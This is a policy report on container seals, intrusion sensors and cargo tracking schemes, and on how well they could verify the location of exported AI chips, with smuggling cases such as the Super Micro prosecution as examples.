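- True alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alarms: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

Officers would have to check about 106 containers for each one that had really been opened. Better detection would hardly help, because even a perfect sensor would add only five true alarms. Almost all the work comes from the false-alarm rate:

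| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 95 | about 2,000 | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half of all alarms are real. The middle row uses the combined limit on false alarms and critical failures that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, set for the sensors it was developing.

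The other way to improve the result is to use the sensors where intrusion is more common. If intruders opened 1% of the containers, the original sensor, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would also produce about as many true alarms as false ones. CBP considered using the devices only on high-risk trade routes, which would have raised the share of true alarms somewhat.

Alarms are useful even when most of them are false. In the first case, an alarm raises the chance that someone opened the container from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. That might justify an X-ray, but probably not accusing the haulier. Of the containers that trigger no alarm, only about 1 in 198,000 has been opened. These figures assume that intruders do not know how to avoid the sensor.

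Whether the alarms are manageable depends on how many containers the agency can check. CBP scanned 4.6% of the containers that arrived by sea in fiscal year 2009, or about 450,000. A 1% false-alarm rate across all arrivals would have added about 98,000 scans, or 22%. A 0.2% rate would have added about 4%.

### The four DHS projects

From 2004 through 2009, DHS's Science and Technology Directorate spent about $60 million on four projects to develop better devices. Nearly $36 million went to the team that wrote the requirements and ran the tests, and about $24 million to the companies and institutes building the prototypes. DHS wanted to produce performance standards that CBP could use to certify products. The trade, rather than DHS, would buy the certified products.

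GAO reviewed the projects in September 2010, in the report GAO-10-887:

| Project | Goal | Test results | Position in September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Container Security Device | Detect intrusion on all six sides | Two prototypes detected doors opening but not holes in the walls reliably | Funding stopped |
| Container Security Device | Detect doors opening or being removed | Two prototypes detected 96 to 100% of openings; one had severe false alarms | One prototype about to enter shipping trials |
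| Hybrid Composite Container | Build a lighter container with sensors in its walls | Container likely to meet ISO standards; one sensor panel failed a durability test | Contract ended; DHS seeking a new one |
| Marine Asset Tag Tracking System (MATTS) | Track containers and relay alarms | 199 of 200 tags arrived, but 13 to 15% had damage | About to enter shipping trials |

The sensors in all three projects had to detect at least 95% of intrusions and run on their own power for 1,680 hours (70 days). The six-sided devices also had to detect a hole three inches across. The Advanced Container Security Device was supposed to detect a person inside as well, and to cost less than $175 per trip.

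The defence company L-3 Communications built one of the six-sided prototypes. It weighed 50 pounds and combined light, sound, carbon dioxide and other sensors. It detected 96% of door openings but only 10% of attempts to penetrate the walls, and almost none of those attempts when cargo was near the device. The other prototype, from the contractor SAIC, filled the container with radio signals and looked for changes in the reflections. It could not reliably detect a three-inch hole and gave so many false alarms that the testers skipped the environmental tests. DHS stopped funding both in autumn 2008.

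SAIC adapted the same technology for the simpler job of monitoring the doors. This version detected 98% of door openings in empty containers and 96% in loaded ones, well within the requirement. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 100% when testers moved the cargo around. Cargo shifts at sea, so a sensor that reacts to this movement is of little use, however well it detects door openings. A revised version in 2010 also had a high false-alarm rate, and testing stopped.

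The Georgia Tech Research Institute had more success by measuring the doors directly. Small units on the doors sent pulses of infrared light to a controller on the frame above, which gave an alarm if a door opened by an inch or more. The device detected every opening in the valid tests, but it gave false alarms or failed under temperature shock, humidity and vibration, and it lacked built-in tamper resistance. DHS judged that a revised version had fixed the problems and planned to try it on containers travelling from Shanghai to Savannah, Georgia.

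The composite container had a steel frame and fibre-reinforced plastic panels, and was 15% lighter than a steel one. Any hole in a panel was meant to break the sensor grid inside it. DHS ended the manufacturer's contract in June 2010 because of the company's internal management problems, but Georgia Tech continued working on the grid.

MATTS, by contrast, used a tag on the outside of the container to report its location and relay messages from a sensor inside, but the tag did not detect intrusion itself. The manufacturer, iControl, sent 200 tagged containers from Yokohama to Los Angeles in two trials. Besides the damage to the tags, battery use in one trial exceeded the required limit. Neither trial included an intrusion sensor, so they did not test whether the tag could relay an alarm.

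For the remaining trials, DHS planned 100 journeys by sea to a US port, but three of its four possible uses involved containers travelling overland by truck, such as those carrying farm produce across the United States from Mexico to Canada. GAO's main criticism was that success at sea would not give reasonable assurance that the devices worked on those overland routes. DHS agreed that it should test every intended use, but said it would issue a first standard for sea routes before it had finished the others.

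### What became of the programme

DHS and CBP moved towards overland routes and a device that resembled a seal. In October 2011 they reported developing the Electronic Chain of Custody device, a variant of one of the four technologies. They began testing it on trucks and trains entering the United States in June 2012 and had completed nearly 1,500 test runs by April 2013. GAO then counted its recommendation as implemented.

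Defense Daily reported that the device replaced the bolt seal and that DHS planned demonstrations with General Motors and Honda on routes from Canada and with Ford on a railway route from Mexico. DHS had long hoped to offer companies that used such devices a "green lane" through customs. But after the year-long demonstration, it was looking for other near-term uses and treating the green lane as a long-term aim, according to Defense Daily's *In Secure Transit Corridor Pilot, DHS Finds More Uses For Conveyance Security*.

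Work on composite containers has lasted longer. *DHS Secure Shipping Project* (Barber, 2023) reports that by July 2023 a DHS project had built twelve 40-foot containers with sensors only on the doors and had nearly completed the first with sensors on all six sides. Some smaller containers with six-sided sensing were already in use, but field trials had been limited and the sensors needed to be more robust. A standard for secure containers was still a long-term goal. Barber illustrated the need for this work with the cocaine, worth about $1 billion, found on the ship MSC Gayane in 2019. Smugglers had brought it aboard by speedboat at sea and used counterfeit seals.

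### Why e-seals did not become universal

Radio rules were an early obstacle, because few countries allowed both ISO frequencies and neither was accepted worldwide. McCormack and colleagues give the example of a seal that complies with Japanese broadcasting rules but doesn't work when the container reaches the United States. Shipping lines in their trials were reluctant to commit to a technology that a later standard might make obsolete.

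E-seals also weren't worth buying until many places had readers, and there was little reason to install readers while few containers had e-seals. The price of the roadside readers in Washington fell from around $18,000 at first to less than $3,000 by the end. Getting permission to install readers was sometimes harder. In Operation Safe Commerce, another US trial programme, several foreign ports refused to let the organisers install them. According to the proposal to ISO for smartphone-readable seals, fixed readers still had trouble when many containers were present at once.

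Price was another problem for disposable e-seals. McCormack and colleagues cite an industry estimate that $10 or less would be reasonable. Manufacturers could reach that price only by producing large batches, but customers were unlikely to place large orders while the seals were expensive.

The firms that would have to pay saw little benefit. Some top-tier CTPAT members told GAO they would rather drop to a lower tier than buy container security devices, because the reduction in inspections was not worth the cost. Importers pointed out that they usually leased their containers and might not have the right to attach anything to them. Two shipping lines liked the composite container for its low weight but did not want to pay extra for the sensors.

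Besides cost, another objection was that a sensor, like a seal, can't show what the shipper packed. GAO warned that a sensor could give a false impression of security. Harmon made the same point about e-seals. If customs officers didn't trust the packing, they would still want to inspect or scan the cargo, and the importer would gain less from the device.

An organisation that controls its own supply chain avoids many of these problems. US Transportation Command, which moves supplies for the American military, put General Electric's door sensors on containers travelling through Karachi to Afghanistan. The company had them working within three weeks of the request, according to an account published by Scott Air Force Base. The account's claim that the system was effective comes from General Electric.

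Commercial shippers can use cheaper seals that a smartphone can read, either from a printed code or from a small chip inside the seal. Some of the chips can also record that a detection wire has broken. According to the proposal to ISO, nearly six million electronic seals had been sold to countries including the United States, India and Brazil. ISO published a technical specification for smartphone-readable seals in March 2023. These seals need no fixed readers, but someone has to hold a phone within about ten centimetres of the chip, so they can't be read automatically at a distance, as ISO 18185 was meant to allow.

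## Tracking where a container is

An e-seal's log can show when somebody opened a container, but not where the container was at the time. Customs authorities and shippers mainly track location either by recording a radio tag on the container each time it passes a reader, or by attaching a tracker that calculates its own position from satellite signals and sends it to them.

### Checkpoints and satellite positions

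An RFID tag stores an identification number but not its location. When a truck drives through a port gate, a reader picks up the tag's number, and the operator's database adds the time and the reader's location. Over a journey, this produces a list of checkpoints, with no record of where the container was between them.

The times of two readings can narrow down what happened between them. For example, if two toll plazas are 120 km apart and a truck averages 60 km/h, readings two hours apart leave no time for a detour. If the readings are five hours apart, three hours are unexplained. The driver may have slept, had a breakdown, or driven up to 90 km off the route and back, and the readings alone can't show which. Extra readers along the route would shorten the gap, but they cost money.

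A satellite tracker compares the arrival times of signals from several navigation satellites to calculate its position. The satellites only transmit, so nobody else learns the position until the tracker sends it over a mobile or satellite network. The specification Kiselev presents for one Russian device lists receivers for the American, Russian and Chinese satellite systems and a mobile connection for sending the results. A tracker that relies on mobile networks can't report from the open sea, and one on a container deep in a stack may not receive the satellite signals.

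Trackers report a container's location at intervals, although people often call this continuous tracking. Under the Eurasian Economic Union rules described below, trackers report every 15 minutes in Belarus and every hour in Russia. A truck travelling at 60 km/h therefore covers 15 km between reports in Belarus and 60 km in Russia. More frequent reports drain the battery faster.

| | RFID tag and readers | Satellite tracker |
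|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only places with a reader | Anywhere with satellite reception and a network connection |
| Power | None of its own for the simplest tags, which run on the reader's signal | A battery, which frequent reports drain |
| Main costs | Readers at every checkpoint | The device, network charges and monitoring staff |
| What a record supports | A tag with this number was near a known reader | The device calculated this position |
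| What a missing record may mean | The tag is late or lost, or the reader missed it | No signal, a flat battery, a fault or interference |

One advantage of a checkpoint reading as evidence is that the reader belongs to the verifier or its contractor and is in a known place, whereas a tracker stays with the holder for the whole journey. But as with e-seals, a copied tag would produce the same reading as the original.

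### Tags for the container, the shipment and the seal

A container can carry several radio devices, and what a reading shows depends on which of them the reader picked up.

Packaging South Asia's *ISO confirms technical specification for RFID tags for freight containers* describes the container identity tag as permanently fixed and read-only, with limited data that identify and describe the container itself. ISO calls it a "licence plate" tag and last confirmed its specification, ISO/TS 10891, in 2018.

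A shipment tag describes the cargo on a particular trip. ISO 17363, *Supply chain applications of RFID* (2013), also calls it a manifest tag. Some of its data are fixed, but users can rewrite the rest and reuse the tag. The standard also covers sensors inside the container and a link to satellite positioning, with bar codes and printed text as a backup for the radio data. A companion standard, ISO 18186, *Freight containers. RFID cargo shipment tag system* (2011), combines shipment tags with internet-based software so that companies can follow a shipment. It is current but under review.

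E-seals remain separate devices, as container users had wanted. According to ISO, the identity tag and the e-seal in ISO 18186 work independently of the shipment tag and send their information in separate messages that don't pass through it.

An RFID reader that detects only the identity tag locates the container, which may be empty. A shipment tag describes what should be inside. To conclude that the declared goods have reached the checkpoint, the verifier also needs an intact seal and a record linking the seal's number to that container.

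### India's seals for exporters

Since 2017, Indian Customs has required trusted exporters who seal containers at their own premises to use RFID bolt seals. This meant that an officer no longer had to supervise the loading. The Central Board of Excise and Customs' *Implementing electronic sealing for containers by exporters* (2017) sets out the rules. Each seal can be used only once, has a unique number and must meet the high-security class of ISO 17712. The exporter buys it directly from an approved vendor and enters its number in the vendor's web application, along with the numbers of the container, truck and export declaration, the time of sealing and the port of exit. Nobody may edit the entry afterwards.

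At the port, an officer scans the seal and compares it with this record. Under the follow-up circular, the Central Board of Excise and Customs' *Implementing Electronic Sealing for Containers by exporters under self-sealing procedure* (2017), officers don't examine a container with an intact seal unless they have intelligence or another good reason. If they find signs of tampering, they must examine the container, which then continues under an ordinary customs seal. A container without an e-seal goes through the usual risk checks.

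The scheme also dealt with the shortage of readers that had held back e-seals elsewhere. Vendors that wanted to sell seals had to supply readers to Customs at their own expense. Customs made the seals compulsory only at ports and depots that had readers, and the first list of these had more than 60 locations. Customs preferred handheld readers because officers could also use them where containers were stacked or loaded.

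By 31 March 2019, over 12,500 exporters had used about 1.6 million seals, according to *Improving facilitation through the use of electronic seals* (2019), an article by Indian Customs in the World Customs Organization's magazine, WCO News. These figures measure adoption, not whether theft or fraud fell. Indian Customs says the seals have reduced the chances of theft but gives no numbers. It also says officers had to use several applications and scanners because each vendor had its own. Customs was developing a single application to replace them.

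The Indian scheme records a container's location at only a few points. Customs officers can read seals at toll plazas as well as ports, but the exporter supplies the first entry, including the time of sealing. That is acceptable when Customs already trusts the exporter and mainly wants to know whether anyone changed the cargo on the way to the port, but it would be a poor way to check an exporter under suspicion.

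The scheme is still in force. The Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs' *Clarification regarding validity period for self-sealing permission to exporters* (2026) confirms that permission to self-seal lasts until Customs withdraws it. The Board's *Automation of Customs processes in import and export* (2026) announces a pilot at Nhava Sheva, near Mumbai, in which reading the e-seal automatically registers the goods with Customs. Other ports are to follow as they install scanners. Practice still varies between ports, however. TaxGuru (2026) reports a July government instruction about exporters in special economic zones, who were having trouble because ports did not all accept the same sealing procedure.

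Indian Customs uses a different device, a seal with satellite positioning, for goods crossing India to or from Nepal and Bangladesh. Officers can use it to track the vehicle's position and speed, as well as the state of the seal.

### East Africa's regional system

Importers can use transit shipments to evade tax. Kenya charges no duty on a container passing through to Uganda, so an importer who secretly sells the contents in Kenya avoids the duty. The diversion of AI chips is a similar problem.

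For years, customs authorities in East Africa relied on convoys, escorts and paper log sheets. Uganda began electronic tracking in 2013. Its neighbours then set up their own systems, which didn't accept each other's seals, so operators had to buy different seals along the route. Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda solved this in 2017 with the Regional Electronic Cargo Tracking System (RECTS). The three countries bought the devices jointly and use one platform, so a single seal can stay on for the whole journey. *Countries in East Africa cut transit time* (Balamaga, 2019) describes the system and was written by the project's manager at the Uganda Revenue Authority.

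The system sends an alert to monitoring centres in each country when a truck leaves its route or someone tampers with the seal. A rapid response team then drives to the spot in a fast vehicle. Most thefts happened on steep stretches of road or in overnight parking yards. Balamaga says the teams often arrived in time to prevent a theft.

Customs tracks only the cargo it considers very high-risk or sensitive, which was about 21% of transit cargo in December 2018. Balamaga gives these average transit times within a country:

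| | 2014 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked cargo | 1.9 days | 1.6 days | −0.3 days |
| Untracked cargo | 4.5 days | 3.1 days | −1.4 days |

He concludes that tracking saves an average of 2.07 days, worth $311 per consignment in escort costs and demurrage (charges for keeping equipment too long). Tracked cargo clearly moves faster, but the figures don't show how much of the difference tracking causes. Customs chose which cargo to track, so the two groups differed from the start, and untracked cargo improved by more over the four years.

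From July to December 2018, RECTS handled just over 32,000 journeys, with almost $370 million in revenue exposed to loss. Balamaga argues only that losing even 1% of that revenue would matter. A 2020 Kenyan study, *Exploring the impact of the Regional Electronic Cargo Tracking System*, comes closer to measuring a benefit. It found that response teams had answered 2,468 high-risk alerts and protected about $37.3 million in revenue, or roughly $15,000 per alert. But this assumes that all of the money would otherwise have been lost, and some of the alerts were for accidents.

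Control of the data also mattered. In TradeMark Africa's *Regional cargo transporters find reprieve in e-tracking*, Uganda's customs commissioner, Dicksons Kateshumbwa, says his agency had difficulty getting data from the 2013 system because private firms ran it. With RECTS, the agency had full control and could intervene within seconds. According to the article, a five-month pilot saved Uganda more than $2.5 million in revenue on goods that would probably have been diverted into the Kenyan market.

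In 2019 the three countries were planning to extend RECTS to Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. TFA Database's June 2023 presentation, *EAC Regional Electronic Cargo Tracking System*, describes the same basic arrangement of seals, a control centre and response teams.

### Navigation seals in the Eurasian Economic Union

The newest of the three schemes covers Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia, which signed the agreement in April 2022. *On the Ratification of the Agreement on the Use of Navigation Seals* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2023) includes an English text. The scheme uses "navigation seals", each made up of a sealing element, such as a cable, and an electronic unit with satellite positioning. Each country appoints an operator, which must run its tracking system around the clock and keep the data for at least three years. As in East Africa, one seal stays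 on for the whole route. The seal also holds electronic copies of the shipping and customs documents.

The EAEU's navigation seal rules apply to shipments that cross at least two member states. The first stage began on 11 February 2026, according to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *On February 11, EAEU starts mandatory use of navigation seals* (2026). It covered alcohol, tobacco and goods under sanctions, and some clothes, shoes and devices travelling by road. The second stage began on 31 July and, with some exemptions, extended the requirement to all goods in customs transit by road and to more of those travelling by rail, according to the Commission's *The second stage of tracking transport operations using navigation seals begins* (2026). Index1520's *Navigation seals* (2026) gives 27 May 2027 as the start of the last stage, which will cover most remaining rail transit. Companies pay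 the operators for the service.

Countries outside the union can now take part too. CargoClub (2026) reported in July that an agreement with them on a shared transit system, which requires navigation seals, had entered into force. The scheme has been compulsory for less than a year, so there is little evidence yet on whether it reduces diversion. Its rules are useful mainly because they define in detail what counts as a suspicious event.

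### Silence, odd routes and false positions

A tracker may stop reporting because somebody has destroyed it or because the truck has entered a tunnel, so the operator has to decide how long to wait before treating silence as a problem. The Eurasian Economic Commission's *Об определении относимых к нештатным ситуациям случаев, возникших в пути следования (перевозки)* (2023), a decision on which events count as incidents, sets the limit at two missed reporting periods in a row. That means 30 minutes in Belarus, one hour in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, and two hours in Kazakhstan and Russia. The authorities can adjust the reporting period to between 1 and 120 minutes. Other incidents include damage to the seal, a battery below 15%, and a truck more than 50 km off its prescribed route.

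A second decision, the Eurasian Economic Commission's *О Порядке совершения действий национальными операторами, уполномоченными операторами (органами) и контролирующими органами* (2023), sets out how to respond to an alert. Within 30 minutes of receiving it, the responsible operator must find the shipment's current or last known position, try to confirm what happened and, if necessary, call the driver or railway. If the operator confirms the incident or can't reach anyone, it reports to the supervising authority. The authority investigates, then has the seal closed again or replaced, ends the tracking, or lets the journey continue.

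Railways can't resolve an alert by phoning a driver, because checking one wagon may mean uncoupling it from the train. Draft Kazakh rules, Kazlogistics' *Правила взаимодействия участников перевозочного процесса и национального оператора информационной системы отслеживания перевозок*, would have the railway stop and inspect the wagon at the nearest suitable station. If the only problem was that the seal had been out of contact for over two hours, and it then sent its position and an intact status before the inspection was finished, the incident would close automatically. This avoids many needless delays, but it leaves the seal's own record as the only evidence about the silent period. The tracking operator would have to pay for delays caused by technical faults, which gives it a good reason to maintain the devices.

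East African staff use more discretion. The Northern Corridor has no official truck stops, so a driver may stop anywhere, according to an official quoted in ITS International's *East Africa uses cargo tracking foils criminals and collect tax*. Monitoring staff watch the truck and contact the driver if it stops too often. Treating every unscheduled stop as an incident would overwhelm the response teams with false alarms, much as the American door sensors would have done to CBP.

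Jamming can also prevent a satellite receiver from calculating its position, and falsified signals can make it calculate the wrong one. Civil airlines report both problems around the world, according to the Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan's *Смягчение последствий сбоев в работе GPS/GNSS* (2025), a safety notice for pilots and air traffic controllers. The disruption is common near conflict zones and military operations. A truck's tracker may lose its position there through no fault of the driver, so a gap in the record is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of guilt.

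False positions are the harder problem for a verifier. A sudden jump of several hundred kilometres is obviously wrong, but a plausible false position on the approved route would not break the 50 km rule. Cryptographically signing the tracker's messages wouldn't solve this. A valid signature shows which device sent the position, but the device may have calculated it from false signals.

Operators therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the tracker. Balamaga says RECTS was about to start using cameras that read number plates at port gates, borders and points along the highways. Operators can check the tracker's reports against where and when the cameras recorded the truck. Fixed RFID readers can serve the same purpose, so checkpoints are still useful in a system with continuous tracking.

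### The bond between tracker and goods

Even an accurate tracker shows only its own location, which may differ from the cargo's. During an earlier attempt to stop the diversion of transit cargo in Kenya, transporters colluded with customs officials and delivered the seals to the border without the goods, according to The Standard's *Tracking tool cuts cargo transit time*.

A verifier who infers the location of the goods from the tracker has to accept that the tracker is still on the container, that nobody has opened the container, and that the declared goods were inside when it was sealed. More accurate positioning doesn't support any of these assumptions. The first two depend on how well the device is attached and whether it detects removal, and the third depends on whoever watched the loading. In the Kenyan case, some of the officials responsible for checking the bond were part of the fraud,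 so a stronger seal alone might not have helped.

The Eurasian agreement allows a navigation seal to be attached to the door locks, elsewhere on the vehicle or to the goods themselves. The draft Kazakh railway rules require the operator's staff to check the seal's number against the shipment, pull the cable tight, and photograph the seal, the cargo compartment and the vehicle's registration number. The rules allow a single seal to tie together the corner fittings of two containers standing door to door on a wagon, but only if both containers are going to the same station and won't be sorted on the way.

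Shipping lines such as Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd have trackers on their own containers, which help them manage their equipment and tell customers when to expect a delivery. Each tracker stays with its container through many cargoes, so its position is good evidence of where the container is but weak evidence of where any particular goods are. Similarly, a tracker in an AI server's packaging is weak evidence of where the server is, because the server can be removed from the packaging.

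The Eurasian agreement generally forbids customs authorities to send officers with a shipment that already has a navigation seal, because the seals are supposed to reduce inspections. But it allows them to escort the most sensitive shipments: alcohol, tobacco, goods under sanctions, and anything for which the security for duties and taxes exceeds $500,000.

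## AI chips as cargo: value, size and adversaries

Many containers of goods are worth less than $500,000, the Eurasian threshold for a customs escort, but about two AI servers are enough to reach it. The chips also stay valuable for years after delivery, and the buyer may be the one who wants to divert them.

### Value and size

Public smuggling cases suggest a price of roughly $30,000 to $37,500 per chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers at the centre of a US prosecution held about 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 per chip, including its share of the server. AI Frontiers mentions more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million that went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, or roughly $37,500 each. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, found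 that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each.

At $30,000 per chip, a server with eight of them is worth $240,000:

| | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container load | 10,000 kg | $50,000 | $5 |
| Packed server with eight chips | 170 kg | $240,000 | about $1,400 |
| One chip on a card | 1.2 kg | $30,000 | $25,000 |

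The weights and the value of the ordinary load are assumed round numbers, and real loads range from waste paper to electronics. Even if the $50,000 figure is off by several times, a chip is worth thousands of times as much per kilogram as ordinary freight.

A 40-foot container can carry roughly 26 tonnes, so bulky packaging would fill it with servers long before they reached the weight limit. Assuming that 50 packed servers fit:

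- Chips: 50 × 8 = 400
- Value: 400 × $30,000 = $12 million
- Equivalent in ordinary containers: $12 million ÷ $50,000 = 240

If ordinary cargo were worth $100,000 per container, the answer would be 120, and at $20,000 it would be 600.

This removes one of the main objections to electronic seals, their cost. DHS's limit of $175 per trip for a six-sided container sensor is 0.35% of a $50,000 load. The same percentage of a $12 million load is $42,000, which would pay for much better equipment and for somebody to travel with the container.

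Smugglers can also afford to spend more on defeating seals. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, a smuggler who diverts a container of servers grosses an extra $6 million to $12 million before paying accomplices. That justifies considerable effort to exploit seal vulnerabilities that hardly matter for a load of furniture.

Smugglers can also move chips in loads smaller than a container. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, little more than the price of one server. Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers move anywhere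 from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. On the assumptions above, 10,000 chips would fill 25 containers.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took about 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Packed as eight-chip servers, they would fit in fewer than 1,200 containers, whereas US ports receive millions of containers a year. Opening containers at random would therefore rarely find them. Keeping a record of every exported chip is more practical, because the chips are few and expensive compared with the goods that customs authorities usually handle.

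### Weeks in transit, years in service

An electronic seal only has to last for a trip of up to 60 days, and a chip's working life starts at about the time the seal comes off. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and smugglers were still moving it in 2024, when it made up about 17% of the chips smuggled to China under Epoch AI's assumptions and 33% under those of the earlier CNAS study. To cover five years of service, verification would have to last about 30 times as long as the longest trip an e-seal is built for.

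During those years, many legitimate events look like tampering. Technicians open servers and replace failed parts, and owners move machines between buildings or sell them. If a data centre with 10,000 chips replaced 5% of them a year, the verifier would receive 500 reports of missing chips annually even if nobody did anything wrong. Recording one replacement seal after a customs inspection during a voyage is manageable, but a chip owner would have to record every replacement, move and sale for years.

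A chip can change owners before it reaches a data centre. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes a chip passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user. He regards every transaction as an opportunity for smuggling. A container also passes through several carriers, but it normally has one consignee, named on the bill of lading before it leaves.

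Export rules may also change. On 16 November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for AI chips exported to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, whose paperwork appeared valid when they left. Exports to those two countries did not require a licence at the time. A verifier therefore needs to know where each chip is now and which conditions applied when it was exported.

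### Four kinds of adversary

A **thief** wants the goods and has no right to them. The thief usually has only a short time with the container, in a parking yard or on a slow stretch of road. Everyone else, including the consignee, wants the theft discovered.

A **colluding intermediary**, such as a haulier, a warehouse, a broker or an employee of the exporter, handles the goods lawfully but helps somebody divert them. The intermediary has more time than a thief and may also be able to write the records.

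A **dishonest buyer** pays for the chips, receives them, and then uses them or passes them on in breach of the licence. Grunewald says smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally and re-exports them. The shell company then disappears, which leaves the verifier with nobody to question.

A **state** controls the border, the police and the courts, and it may want the chips for itself or decline to help foreign officials look for them. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so an American agency that located a diverted server there could not expect the local police to seize it.

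| Adversary | Control over the goods | What a container seal contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Brief and unlawful | A barrier, and evidence for the next person who looks |
| Colluding intermediary | Lawful, for part of the journey | Evidence, if someone outside the scheme has the seal number and checks it |
| Dishonest buyer | Lawful and lasting | Very little, because the buyer removes the seal |
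| State | Control over the territory and access to it | Nothing without an agreement to admit inspectors |

Ordinary commercial seals mainly protect against thieves and smugglers who hide drugs in other people's cargo. Having a witness at the sealing and sending the seal number ahead help protect against some dishonest intermediaries. But these measures all assume an honest consignee, which has good reason to report a problem because the missing goods would be its own.

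Customs transit is an important exception to the focus on thieves, because East African customs authorities track transit cargo knowing that the importer may be dishonest. The scheme is workable because a customs officer, rather than the importer, checks the seal when the truck leaves the country. The check takes place at a customs-run border post, usually within a few days. If the truck doesn't arrive, the authorities still have some chance of finding it on a Kenyan road.

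Exported chips never reach a comparable final checkpoint. They stay in the buyer's building, so any later inspection takes place there.

### The Super Micro prosecution

In the largest public case, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The charges were conspiracy to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiracy to smuggle goods and conspiracy to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

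According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and false records named it as the end user. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $240,000 each, that would be more than 2,000 servers, or about 42 container loads, in a few weeks. An annual inspection would have been far too slow to catch these shipments.

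The inspections that did take place were apparently no better. Prosecutors say the defendants arranged for thousands of non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes. That many real eight-chip servers would be worth about $500 million at the average price. Prosecutors say some of the same replicas were later set out for a US Department of Commerce inspection, and that Sun made false statements to the inspecting officer.

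An auditor who counted correctly in that warehouse would learn only how many server-shaped objects were present, not which chips, if any, they contained, because a sticker is a weak link between an identity and a chip.

The second inspection added less evidence than it seems. Different people carried out the company audit and the government visit for different employers, but both looked at objects chosen by the same holder, in a warehouse that holder rented. Whatever misled the first inspector could therefore mislead the second. A useful second check would need another source of evidence, such as a response from the chip itself or a record that the holder doesn't control.

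Some of the most informative evidence concerned the buying company, which, according to the indictment, lacked the capacity to store or use the quantity of servers it was ordering. Anyone who compared its purchases with its floor space and electricity supply would have had reason to be suspicious, even without inspecting the servers.

The case also involves more than one kind of alleged adversary: the buyer, the broker, and two defendants who worked for the exporter. If Super Micro had put a tamper-evident seal on each server, their value would have depended partly on a company whose co-founder is now accused of taking part.

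Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Liaw is next due in court on 3 May 2027 and that Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account considerably more credible, but a court has yet to test the allegations against Liaw and Chang.

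### Southeast Asian routes and Megaspeed

Kondi's report for C4ADS describes three routes by which restricted chips probably reach users in China. The 56 chips bought between July 2025 and January 2026 took the first route, direct purchase by universities and research institutes. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, also reports purchases by blacklisted universities. These purchases blur the distinction between a dishonest buyer and a state. A university may be acting for itself, but an American inspector would need the Chinese government's consent to visit its computer room.

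The second route ran through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS found the 50 shipments in trade data, so they had passed through customs and left a record. Their containers or boxes may well have arrived with every seal intact, because a seal protects a shipment equally well whoever the buyer is.

The third is opaque corporate ownership. C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS thinks Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into possible export control violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Epoch AI says Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro indictment appear to be different companies.

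The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips to China rests partly on a gap between two counts. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at the company's sites equivalent to about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1.7 billion. That is a good reason to investigate, but chips absent from the catalogue are not necessarily in China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

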